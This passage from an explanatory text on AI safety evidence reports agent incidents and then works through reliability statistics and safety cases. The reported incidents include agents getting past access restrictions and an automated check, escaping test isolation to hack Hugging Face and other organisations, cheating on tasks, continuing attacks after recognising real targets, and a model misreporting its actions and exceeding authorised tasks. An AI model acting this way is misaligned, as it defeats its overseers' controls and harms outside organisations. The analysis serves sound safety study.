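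All the authors work for OpenAI, and outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment because the conversations are private. As a substitute that outsiders could use, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and the replays correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Outside researchers could use this as a rough check, especially for comparing companies, but the conversations were more than a year old when GPT-5 came out.

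Old conversations also contain no requests that depend on a tool the old model lacked. Re-weighting the conversations cannot supply them, just as it could not supply the missing dim photographs. Tasks that last for hours pose a similar problem, and OpenAI says that tests should match the length of the tasks in real use.

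## AI agents on long tasks: failures found in use at OpenAI and elsewhere

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. The model chooses an action, such as running code, editing a file or opening a web page, reads the result, and then chooses the next action, until it judges that the task is finished. A chat assistant usually replies within seconds or minutes, but an agent may work for hours or days and take hundreds of steps that nobody watches.

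More steps mean more attempts. Suppose an agent runs into a restriction, and each attempt to get past it succeeds with probability $p$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a $p=0.1\%$ chance of success, a model that tries once succeeds 0.1% of the time, while one that tries up to 1,000 times succeeds 63% of the time. A short test measures something close to the first figure. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, and an agent that learns from its failures may succeed more often than calculated.

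OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. A likely reason is that the user usually sets the limits at the start, and hours of files, error messages and notes then pile up after them.

Finally, steps that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. A company might let an agent read its salary file, write summaries and post messages to staff. An agent that does all three could publish everyone's pay. A safety check that evaluates each action separately would not flag the problem.

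### What OpenAI saw in internal use

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

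In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post on a public website. To do so, it spent about an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access, whereas earlier models had given up.

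The earlier models' good behaviour was therefore weak evidence that the restrictions worked, because it did not show what would happen when a model kept trying.

OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other contestants had already copied the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. This did no obvious harm, but it shows that pausing a model can't undo what it has already done outside the company.

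In another case, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. An automated check blocked its first attempt, and the model worked around the check. Its comments to the user and its written reasoning both described this openly. Anyone who read the whole session could have seen what it was doing, but the check examined only single actions.

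### The repair, step by step

OpenAI then made several changes before it let staff use the model again:

1. Its researchers turned the failures into new tests. These incident-derived tests, meaning tests built from failures that people observed in use, were meant to resemble real sessions in content and length.
2. They trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.
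3. They built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops. If the model seems to be getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether it should continue. Users also got better tools for inspecting long sessions.
4. They replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on.
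5. They restored limited access and kept monitoring it.

This is an example of staged deployment, in which developers first release a system to a small, monitored group and keep the ability to pause or withdraw it. Here the group was OpenAI's staff, so the company could study the failures before any customer encountered them.

### How strong the evidence for the repair is

In the replay, the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the model's unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company restored access several weeks before it published the account on 20 July, and says it saw no serious circumvention in that time.

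OpenAI gives no counts for either claim. If it replayed 20 situations and the monitor caught the misconduct every time, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for the Ariane 4 flights. The weeks without a serious incident are also hard to interpret without knowing how many sessions there were.

OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat its misconduct in a replay, because its choices are partly random and the reconstructed environment is not exact. If the model behaves well the second time, the replay doesn't test whether the monitor would catch the misconduct. Replays also risk testing the safeguards on the cases that inspired them, which is like scoring an image classifier on its training photographs. OpenAI doesn't mention setting aside any incidents for a separate test.

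OpenAI's judgement of severity is also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model explored its user's machines and tried to enter those of other employees, without a good reason. In another, it tried to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine that had frozen, but the command timed out. If OpenAI called this case minor partly because the command failed, the label partly reflects luck. The damage would probably have been limited to one machine, though, so the label may still be right.

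A monitor's performance also depends on how often it raises false alarms, as it did for the sepsis alarm. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt users less. OpenAI says this did not weaken the safeguards, but it gives no figures for how much misconduct the monitor missed before and after the change.

Still, the improvement is plausible, because a monitor that reads the whole session has information that a check on single actions lacks. The evidence is enough to justify restoring access for a small group under observation, which is all OpenAI used it for. A wide release would need published rates, and preferably an outside check.

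### Faults that nobody has seen yet

Tests derived from past incidents can miss faults that have not yet occurred. Waymo's November update addressed the cause its engineers had identified, but its cars kept passing school buses for other reasons. OpenAI acknowledges this limit, writing that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It therefore pairs the tests with limited, monitored release, so that staff can find new faults while few people are exposed to them and turn each into a test before expanding access. OpenAI also reports that better results on its incident-derived tests led to safer behaviour in use, but again gives no figures.

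This is a sensible answer for faults that are fairly common and do little harm the first time. It works less well for rare ones, which a small trial will probably miss, just as OpenAI's simulation of past conversations would. A larger trial is more likely to reveal them, but it exposes more people to them.

Monitored release also depends on someone noticing the first signs of a problem and telling the people who can act on them. This process failed at OpenAI during the same weeks.

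### The attack on Hugging Face

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators linked unusual activity on the company's network to a recent attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack while taking a test of hacking ability. An internal research model was mainly responsible, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately, without internet access, got online, exchanged messages and broke into outside systems.

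In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally left the new long-task safeguards off because the test was meant to measure the most the models could do. So the claim that nobody had seen a serious circumvention since access resumed may well be true of the staff's sessions. The safeguards covered those sessions, but the failure happened in a test at the same company. Staged deployment could not have helped, because the agents did the damage before any release.

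OpenAI had some warning of the failure. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff closed the route they knew about, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. At Kenwood High School, too, the information existed but the person making the decision didn't have it.

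Difficult tasks led to much of the misconduct. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already obtained the expected answer by cheating but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and withdrew, while others recorded similar doubts but carried on.

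OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. It also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both results suggest that the released products are much safer than the models under test. The second probably overstates how well the monitoring would work on an unfamiliar incident, because OpenAI improved it with hindsight from this one.

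METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May or most of the week after the attack, when the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network.

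OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New training rewards models for stopping when they recognise that a task is broken or impossible, which addresses the cause more directly than another barrier would. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and now wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, instead of waiting until a release is near.

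### How one disclosure led to others

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company stopped its hacking tests on 23 July and began a review of 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

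All three incidents happened in or around test environments run by Irregular, a company that measures the hacking ability of AI models for several developers. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident involving OpenAI's models, according to a 4 August statement by OpenAI (2026). Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Meta did not name the model, but The Information identified it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

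Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Irregular said it had informed all the relevant developers in late July.

The first-hand statements therefore show that one developer searched its records because of another's disclosure, but they don't show that Meta or Google did. Those two companies more likely learned the news from Irregular, which reviewed its logs after working with a customer on the problem. Even so, OpenAI's disclosure indirectly led to several older incidents becoming known.

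In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July during a test that had begun three days earlier. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another developer's models. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

| Developer of the model | Who ran the test | Why the model had internet access | Did it take real systems for part of the test? |
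|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | OpenAI | It got past the restrictions | No, some agents recognised a third party |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Misconfiguration | Yes, at least at first |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Misconfiguration | Yes |
| Meta | Irregular | Misconfiguration | Probably |
| Google | Irregular | Misconfiguration | Yes, at first, according to Google |
| OpenAI and another developer | UK AI Security Institute | The institute allowed it | Unclear, the instructions did not say how to use the internet |

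The source for Meta's entry in the third column is a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), which cites press reports that Irregular had failed to block internet access.

### A shared supplier and a mistaken belief

Four developers reported incidents in Irregular's tests, but Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a name for the simulated company and checked whether anyone was using it, but they missed a little-known website with the same name. In a handful of runs, models that were supposed to attack the simulated company targeted the real one.

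That explanation is probably too narrow. Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios, and only one depended on a shared name. The common cause was an internet connection that neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew was open. If it had been closed, an unlucky choice of name would have done no harm. Test environments, like training data, can go out of date. Someone may register a matching website after engineers have built the test, so Irregular now wants to recheck names before every run.

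The incidents were rare and easy to miss. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. The logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real system given the chance, because most of those runs may have had no working connection.

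Anthropic had told its models that the environment was a simulation without internet access, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. ChatGPT's testers had worried about the reverse, evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's prompt also set no limits on where the models could search. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It contrasts them with OpenAI's incidents, in which the agents had to break out of their environment before they could reach anyone outside it.

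This account reasonably explains how the attacks began, but it is less convincing about why some continued. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real but continued in all of them. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded on poor evidence that it was still in a simulation. It published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic agrees that this behaviour fell short. Only the newest model, an internal research version, stopped when it realised that its target was real, and it had already broken in by then. As Anthropic also points out, one incident per model, each in a different scenario, is too little to show that newer models behave better.

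Gemini entered three companies' systems during safety tests. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model stopped in all three cases, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. Google had decided not to announce the incidents because it thought its safety measures had worked. Stopping limited the damage, but the measures had not kept the model out of the companies' systems.

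Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks, much as OpenAI found for ChatGPT's. Unlike the earlier cases, where tests were usually easier than use, these tests were more dangerous than ordinary use, because developers had removed safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on isolation to make that safe. When the isolation failed, little else protected real organisations from the models. Stating more clearly which systems were in scope, or checking every connection before each test, might have prevented several incidents with very little effort.

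### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, internal testing at OpenAI caught a problem before release. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

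The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. The long-running model had also been more persistent and less likely to stay within limits. Two examples aren't enough to show that one trait causes the other, but Jain did describe safety as a trade-off. Developers who reward an agent for finishing difficult tasks have good reason to check what it does when it can't finish them.

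This time OpenAI blocked a release over a failure in behaviour despite gains in usefulness, as it had promised to do after the GPT-4o episode. Astra's faults also resemble those the incidents had exposed. Tests built from those incidents may have found them, but the press accounts don't identify the tests or give failure rates. No one can compare the test results with the model's behaviour in use, because it never reached users.

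Shelving a release protects customers but doesn't make training and testing safer. OpenAI is still reviewing what its models did in earlier tests, during which one reached an Australian health system database. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI will keep the underlying model for further reinforcement learning. At the end of September, however, OpenAI still had training of its most advanced models on hold because an agent had got past an internet restriction and contacted a public chatbot. The controls OpenAI announced in August had evidently left a gap. The company has since added monitoring that should flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes. In July, the alert that started OpenAI's investigation came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face.

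## How a failure in one setting should change a judgement about another

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face gave Anthropic good reason to search its own records. A record without known failures is often weaker evidence than it seems, and two companies that run similar tests may share a weakness. Both points can be roughly quantified.

### What a clean record proves

The calculation for Ariane 4's 57 successful flights works for any number $n$ of independent trials without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate $q$ at 95% confidence is the value that makes such a record only 5% likely:

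$$(1-q)^n=0.05.$$

When $q$ is small, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so $nq\approx\ln 20\approx 3$ and

$$q\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand clean trials therefore support a claim of no more than 3 failures per thousand, and a million support 3 per million.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Even in the easiest case, where no one dies, a company would need to drive its cars about 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate near the 2013 figure to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

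Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot establish a car's safety before it goes on sale. Their estimates of how long the driving would take now look pessimistic, because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week in autumn 2025 and at that rate would reach 275 million in under three years. But the calculation assumes that the car stays the same, and a software release during that period led to the repeated passing of buses. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, a researcher defends such calculations as a check on the best possible case. If a company has too few miles even assuming that nothing changes, its claim is certainly too strong.

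Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After a thousand hours without a failure, the program therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another thousand. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Before the observer could give the program even a 50% chance of running a billion hours without failing, it would already have to have run that long without failing, which would take a single machine about 114,000 years.

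Engineers usually do know something before testing starts, and it can make a large difference. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suppose that a company has confidence $c$ that its car meets a goal $g$, a death rate a hundredth of the human rate $h$. They then assume the worst about everything the company hasn't specified. The number of death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers comes to about

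$$n=\frac{\ln\left(19\,\frac{1-c}{c}\right)}{h-g}.$$

The answer is 69 million miles with $c=90\%$, a quarter of RAND's figure, and 476 million with $c=10\%$. The lower figure is justified only if the company has good grounds for the 90%, such as a simple emergency-stop system that engineers have checked thoroughly.

### The same record in a different setting

Littlewood and Strigini point out that when people speak of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. In an invented example, a company's driverless shuttles make a million trips in one city without a failure, so the company can be about 95% confident that the failure rate there is at most 3 per million. On 0.1% of those trips, or 1,000, the shuttle passed road works where a worker was directing traffic by hand. The company now wants to operate in a second city, where shuttles would pass such road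 works on 2% of trips.

| | Clean trips | Bound on failures, per million | Share in second city | Contribution, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road works | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| Everything else | 999,000 | 3 | 98% | 3 |

Adding the contributions gives a bound of about 63 failures per million trips, 21 times the bound for the first city. Each of the two separate bounds has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so we can be at least 90% confident that both are right. The record isn't enough to establish that the shuttles are as safe in the second city, though they may be.

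Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, offer a slightly better calculation. A clean record is believable, at the 95% level, as long as the shuttles should have had no more than about three failures in total. The worst case for the second city puts all three where they add most to its failure rate. One expected failure in the 1,000 road-works trips means a rate of 1 in 1,000 there, which adds 20 per million in the second city. One expected failure among the other trips adds only about 1 per million. If $w_i$ is the share of situation $i$ in the new setting and $n_i$ the number of clean trips that included it, the bound is

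$$\max_i\left(\frac{w_i}{n_i}\right)\ln 20=\frac{0.02}{1{,}000}\times 3=60\text{ per million}.$$

This holds with the full 95% confidence. It is lower than 63 because the first method assumed the worst case for both kinds of trip at once.

The road works are 20 times as common in the second city, so the million trips provide only as much evidence as 50,000 trips driven there. If the company adds 19,000 clean trips past road works, the bound returns to 3 per million, although the total number of trips rises by less than 2%. In an example by Bishop and Povyakalo, a system passes 3,000 tests, of which only six cover the rarest situation. If that situation becomes ten percentage points more common, the bound rises 40-fold, but it rises only 2.2-fold if 300 extra tests of that situation are included.

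If the first city had no such road works, $n_i$ would be zero and the record would be consistent with the shuttles failing every time they met one. The bound would then be about 2%, or 20,000 per million. Similarly, the Ariane 4 record included no flights under the conditions that caused flight 501 to fail.

All of this requires a list of the situations that matter. A company that did not think to count road works would still claim 3 per million in the second city. The list is easier to complete in a closed environment. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) mentions a self-moving crane in a factory and a heavy truck in an open-cast mine, which do limited tasks that engineers understand well.

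Zhao and colleagues consider a case where nobody lists the situations and the company has only a general opinion about the new city. Its car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, and the company wants to claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers in City B. If the company is certain that the car's death rate is no higher in B than in A, it needs no more miles. It needs about 19 million death-free miles in B if it is 99% sure, and about 170 million if it is 80% sure.

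The last figure is more than twice what the company needed in City A, where it started from scratch, because the company had strong prior confidence in its car only for City A. For City B it has only the 80% confidence. More miles in A do little to remove the remaining 20% doubt, which is about B. A very long clean record in A can even increase that doubt, because it suggests that A may be an unusually easy place to drive. The same figures apply when A is an old version of the software and B is a new one.

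### What "proven in use" requires

Engineers call a component "proven in use" when they argue that it has worked for so long elsewhere that it is reliable enough for a new job. Zhao and colleagues note that such arguments are part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the statistical guidance in IEC 61508 for existing software is "informative", meaning advisory and not required.

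Bishop and Povyakalo list the standard's assumptions for a system that acts only when something calls on it, such as an emergency shutdown:

1. The test cases have the same distribution as the cases in operation.
2. The test runs are independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
3. An adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs.
4. There are more than 100 test cases.
5. None of them fails.

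AI systems often fail to meet the first three conditions. Most moves to a new hospital, city or group of users violate the first, unless someone corrects for the change. Anthropic's hacking tests did not meet the third, because the earliest of the three incidents happened in April and nobody noticed it until July. For the same reason, the wide use of Epic's sepsis model was weak evidence of its accuracy.

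The second assumption is doubtful for cars that drive the same streets every day or agents that exchange messages. Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assessors can do without this assumption if they include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that, after fixing a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes on the record, and assume that the fix changed nothing, than to restart the count from zero. Developers may be tempted to restart, which seems strict because it throws away the earlier successes, but it also removes the failure from the record. With one failure in $n$ trips, the 95% upper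 bound on the failure rate is about $4.7/n$, instead of $3/n$ with none. If a shuttle failed early in testing, the company would need nearly 1.6 million trips to claim a rate of 3 failures per million, compared with a million if it restarted the count.

Assuming that a fix did nothing can be too pessimistic when engineers have found the cause and tested the repair directly. It can also be too optimistic. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair may introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could make the system.

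A developer's reputation is also weaker evidence than it may appear. If all $n$ products of a development method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the eleventh product therefore has about an 8% chance of failing. They consider even this estimate optimistic, because the new product is seldom similar enough to the old ones.

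### What a failure elsewhere adds

A clean record is good evidence about another setting only if everything that affects failures is the same there, or if someone can correct for what has changed. A failure is informative under a weaker condition, because the second setting needs to share only its cause. The earlier cases include several ways in which this can happen:

| What the systems share | Example |
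|---|---|
| A component | Every hospital with Epic's first sepsis model had the same weights |
| Data | Many leaf classifiers learned from the same photographs on plain backgrounds |
| A supplier | Irregular ran hacking tests for four AI developers |
| A design assumption | OpenAI's training and its user trial both treated users' approval as a sign of a good reply |
| A human role | At Kenwood High School and at OpenAI, a warning or a cancellation had to reach the person making the decision |

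Two systems can also fail together even when different teams built them separately. Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons: the teams may make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everyone. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each system fails on a random half of the hard ones, and that neither fails on the rest. Each then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If each system's failures were instead spread randomly over all inputs, both would fail on about 25 inputs per million. Because the failures are confined to the hard inputs, both fail on about 2,500. When one system fails on an input, the other has a 50% chance of failing on it too. A competitor's failure is therefore worth investigating even if the two products share no parts.

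To put a number on the inference, let $s$ be the probability that the second system shares the cause, and $p$ the base rate, meaning how often systems of this kind have the fault anyway. If the cause is shared, the second system has the fault. If it isn't, the second system has it with probability $p$. The total is

$$s+(1-s)p.$$

Suppose an update makes the invented company's shuttles drive past about 1 in 100 workers holding stop signs. A second company buys its camera software from the same supplier. Before hearing about the failure, its engineers thought there was a 5% chance that their own vehicles had this fault. They now think there is a 60% chance that the cause lies in the shared software and affects their vehicles too. If it doesn't, their earlier estimate of 5% still applies, so the overall chance is $0.6+0.4\times0.05=62\%$.

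The engineers can now look at how their own vehicles behave near road works. If a vehicle with the fault fails in 1% of encounters, it gets through $n$ of them cleanly with probability $0.99^n$, while a vehicle without the fault always does. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the fault is present after $n$ clean encounters is

$$\frac{0.62\times0.99^n}{0.62\times0.99^n+0.38}.$$

The probability that the vehicle is faulty is about 50% after 50 clean encounters and about 1% after 500. A faulty vehicle would have a 61% chance of getting through 50 encounters without a failure, so 50 is weak evidence, even if it may feel like a lot to a team that watched every one.

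The value of $s$ is a judgement, so it is worth seeing how much the answer depends on it:

| Chance that the cause is shared | Before any encounters | After 50 clean encounters | After 500 clean encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 62% | 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 91% | 85% | 6% |

Engineers who disagree about $s$ will disagree about whether to suspend the service today, but after 500 clean encounters they will mostly agree. The assumed failure rate matters more at that stage. If the fault appeared in only 0.1% of encounters, 500 clean ones would leave the chance at about 50%.

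Only encounters with a worker directing traffic count. If these occur on 0.1% of trips, the second company would need half a million ordinary trips to collect 500 of them. If they occur on 2% of trips, it would need 25,000.

### Which differences between settings matter

No two settings are identical, so anyone who wants to dismiss a failure elsewhere can find a difference to point to. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) provides a way to decide which differences matter. It covers transportability, which means using the results of an experiment in one population to work out a treatment's effect in another, where researchers can only observe.

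In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. Suppose the treatment helps 10% of younger people and 30% of older ones. If 30% of people in Los Angeles are older, the treatment helps 16% of people there. If half of the people in New York are older, it should help 20% of people there. This is the same re-weighting used for the dim photographs, and it is valid if people of the same age respond the same way in both cities.

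Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and found that New Yorkers have more of it. Skill rises with age but has no effect on the treatment or the outcome. If New Yorkers have more skill because they learn languages earlier, the effect is still 16%, but if they have more skill because they are older, it isn't. Both explanations can produce exactly the same records, so the researchers would need to know why the cities differ from some source other than more data of the same kind.

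Pearl and Bareinboim represent this knowledge in a selection diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a square marked S points to each variable whose cause might work differently in the two settings. Leaving out a square means assuming that the variable's cause works the same way in both. If every variable has a square, nothing is known to be the same in both settings, so we can't use a result from one to draw conclusions about the other.

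Their theory concerns the effects of treatments, but the same kind of diagram is useful for failures. For the first version of the sepsis alarm, the main path is

$$\text{sepsis}\rightarrow\text{doctor's suspicion}\rightarrow\text{orders for tests and drugs}\rightarrow\text{score}.$$

A second path runs from sepsis through vital signs to the score. When the diagram is used to compare Michigan with another hospital, squares mark where the two may differ. One square points to sepsis, because the patients differ, and another points to the orders, because doctors elsewhere may order tests sooner or later. No square points to the score, because the model had the same weights at both hospitals.

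Late alarms are a risk at both hospitals because the score has no square, but the number of late alarms may differ because of the two squares elsewhere. Any differences in the hospitals' size, region or budget affect the fault only if they change something on one of the paths. In the revised model, each hospital trained its own copy, so the score needs a square too, and a result from one hospital is weaker evidence about the next.

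Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Researchers risk little by warning that a result may not apply elsewhere. In Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams, a square marks a mechanism that may differ between two settings. Leaving the square out is a definite claim that the mechanism is the same in both, which a critic can check.

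### From a report of a failure to a revised safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The National Academies in the United States recommend a similar approach to dependable software, with explicit claims, evidence for them and people with the expertise to judge it. When a failure occurs elsewhere, the people responsible for a safety case can take five steps. The second shuttle company's would look like this:

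1. State the mechanism precisely enough that it could turn out to be wrong. "The updated camera software misses a stop sign when a person is holding it" is a mechanism. "The shuttles are unsafe near road works" is only a description of the result.
2. List what the two systems share, and draw the path from cause to failure. The company would ask the supplier which version of the software each fleet uses. If its own vehicles still have the version from before the update, $s$ falls sharply.
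3. Estimate exposure. The company needs to know how often its vehicles meet workers with stop signs, how many times they have already done so, and whether anyone would have noticed a failure.
4. Test the mechanism in the second setting. The company could stage 500 encounters on a closed road, using its own vehicles and the kinds of signs that workers in its city hold.
5. Revise the safety case. If the case claims that the vehicles stop for workers, the company should withdraw that claim until the test is finished and route its vehicles around road works in the meantime. If the test is clean, it can restore the claim and record the software version to which it applies.

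The staged test in the fourth step also needs checking, because it may leave out whatever causes the failure, as the simulations of calculator hacking apparently did. The company could run the first company's faulty software through the same 500 encounters, where it should fail about five times. If it never fails, the test is probably too easy, and a clean result for the company's own vehicles is weak evidence that they don't share the fault.

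Investigators may be unable to determine which mechanism caused a failure. When the kind of failure is uncertain, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calculates the confidence in a vehicle's safety for each possibility and uses the lowest. For example, if a vehicle has failed twice and each failure could be either of two kinds, then none, one or both may have been of the first kind. Using the lowest confidence prevents investigators from choosing a convenient explanation, but it may keep a safe vehicle off the road until someone finds the real cause.

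The fifth step also prevents the common mistake of assuming that different kinds of evidence make up for each other's weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini observe that people usually combine such evidence informally and unconvincingly. A company might cite a long clean record, a good development process and a successful test. If all three exclude workers with stop signs, together they provide no evidence about how the system responds to them.

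### Objections to reasoning from one case to another

Two failures can look alike but be unrelated, as may be true of Waymo's failures at school buses and on a flooded road. Littlewood and Strigini also say that no convincing measure of similarity between software products exists, which makes any value of $s$ look arbitrary. For this reason, $s$ should be the probability that a named cause is present in both systems, not a measure of how similar two incidents appear. Engineers can often check for a shared cause by asking for a version number or a list of training data. Where they can't, a direct test matters more than the starting estimate unless that estimate was extreme, as the table above shows.

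Hindsight is harder to guard against. After a failure, investigators know which of a system's thousands of features mattered, so the cause seems obvious and the next system seems to have it too. People who reason this way will set $s$ too high and spend their time on false alarms. They can reduce the problem by writing down the suspected mechanism and what it predicts for the second system before they look at its records. They can also track how often a failure elsewhere had the same cause in their own systems. If a company has investigated ten such failures and found the same cause in its own systems three times, 30% is a better starting point for $s$ than an impression from the latest report. Ten cases are a small sample and may not resemble the eleventh, but they would at least show that a team that always starts at 90% is overconfident.

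The first step is possible even for learned models, because a useful mechanism doesn't have to describe the inside of the model. Engineers could find the failed conversion in Ariane 5's code, whereas nobody can find a line in a neural network that makes an agent go right. But "the agent goes to the end of the level wherever the coin is" predicts what will happen in a new level, and anyone can test it by moving the coin. Kamran and colleagues similarly tested whether the sepsis scores depended on doctors' orders by changing which predictions they counted.

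A failure in one system is weaker evidence about a second system when the second is a different model, because even a new random seed in training can change how a network behaves outside the test. Shared training data is still a reason to look for the same fault, but a much weaker reason than shared weights.

The most difficult objection is that the two settings may differ in ways nobody has observed. A selection diagram includes only the variables that somebody thought of, and re-weighting corrects only for those that somebody measured. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) shows that when a variable is missing, the usual corrections can make a model look better in the new setting than it is. The missing variable might be a characteristic of the people who wrote the texts, or information that the model loses when it converts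 text into numbers.

The researchers respond by calculating how bad the error could be:

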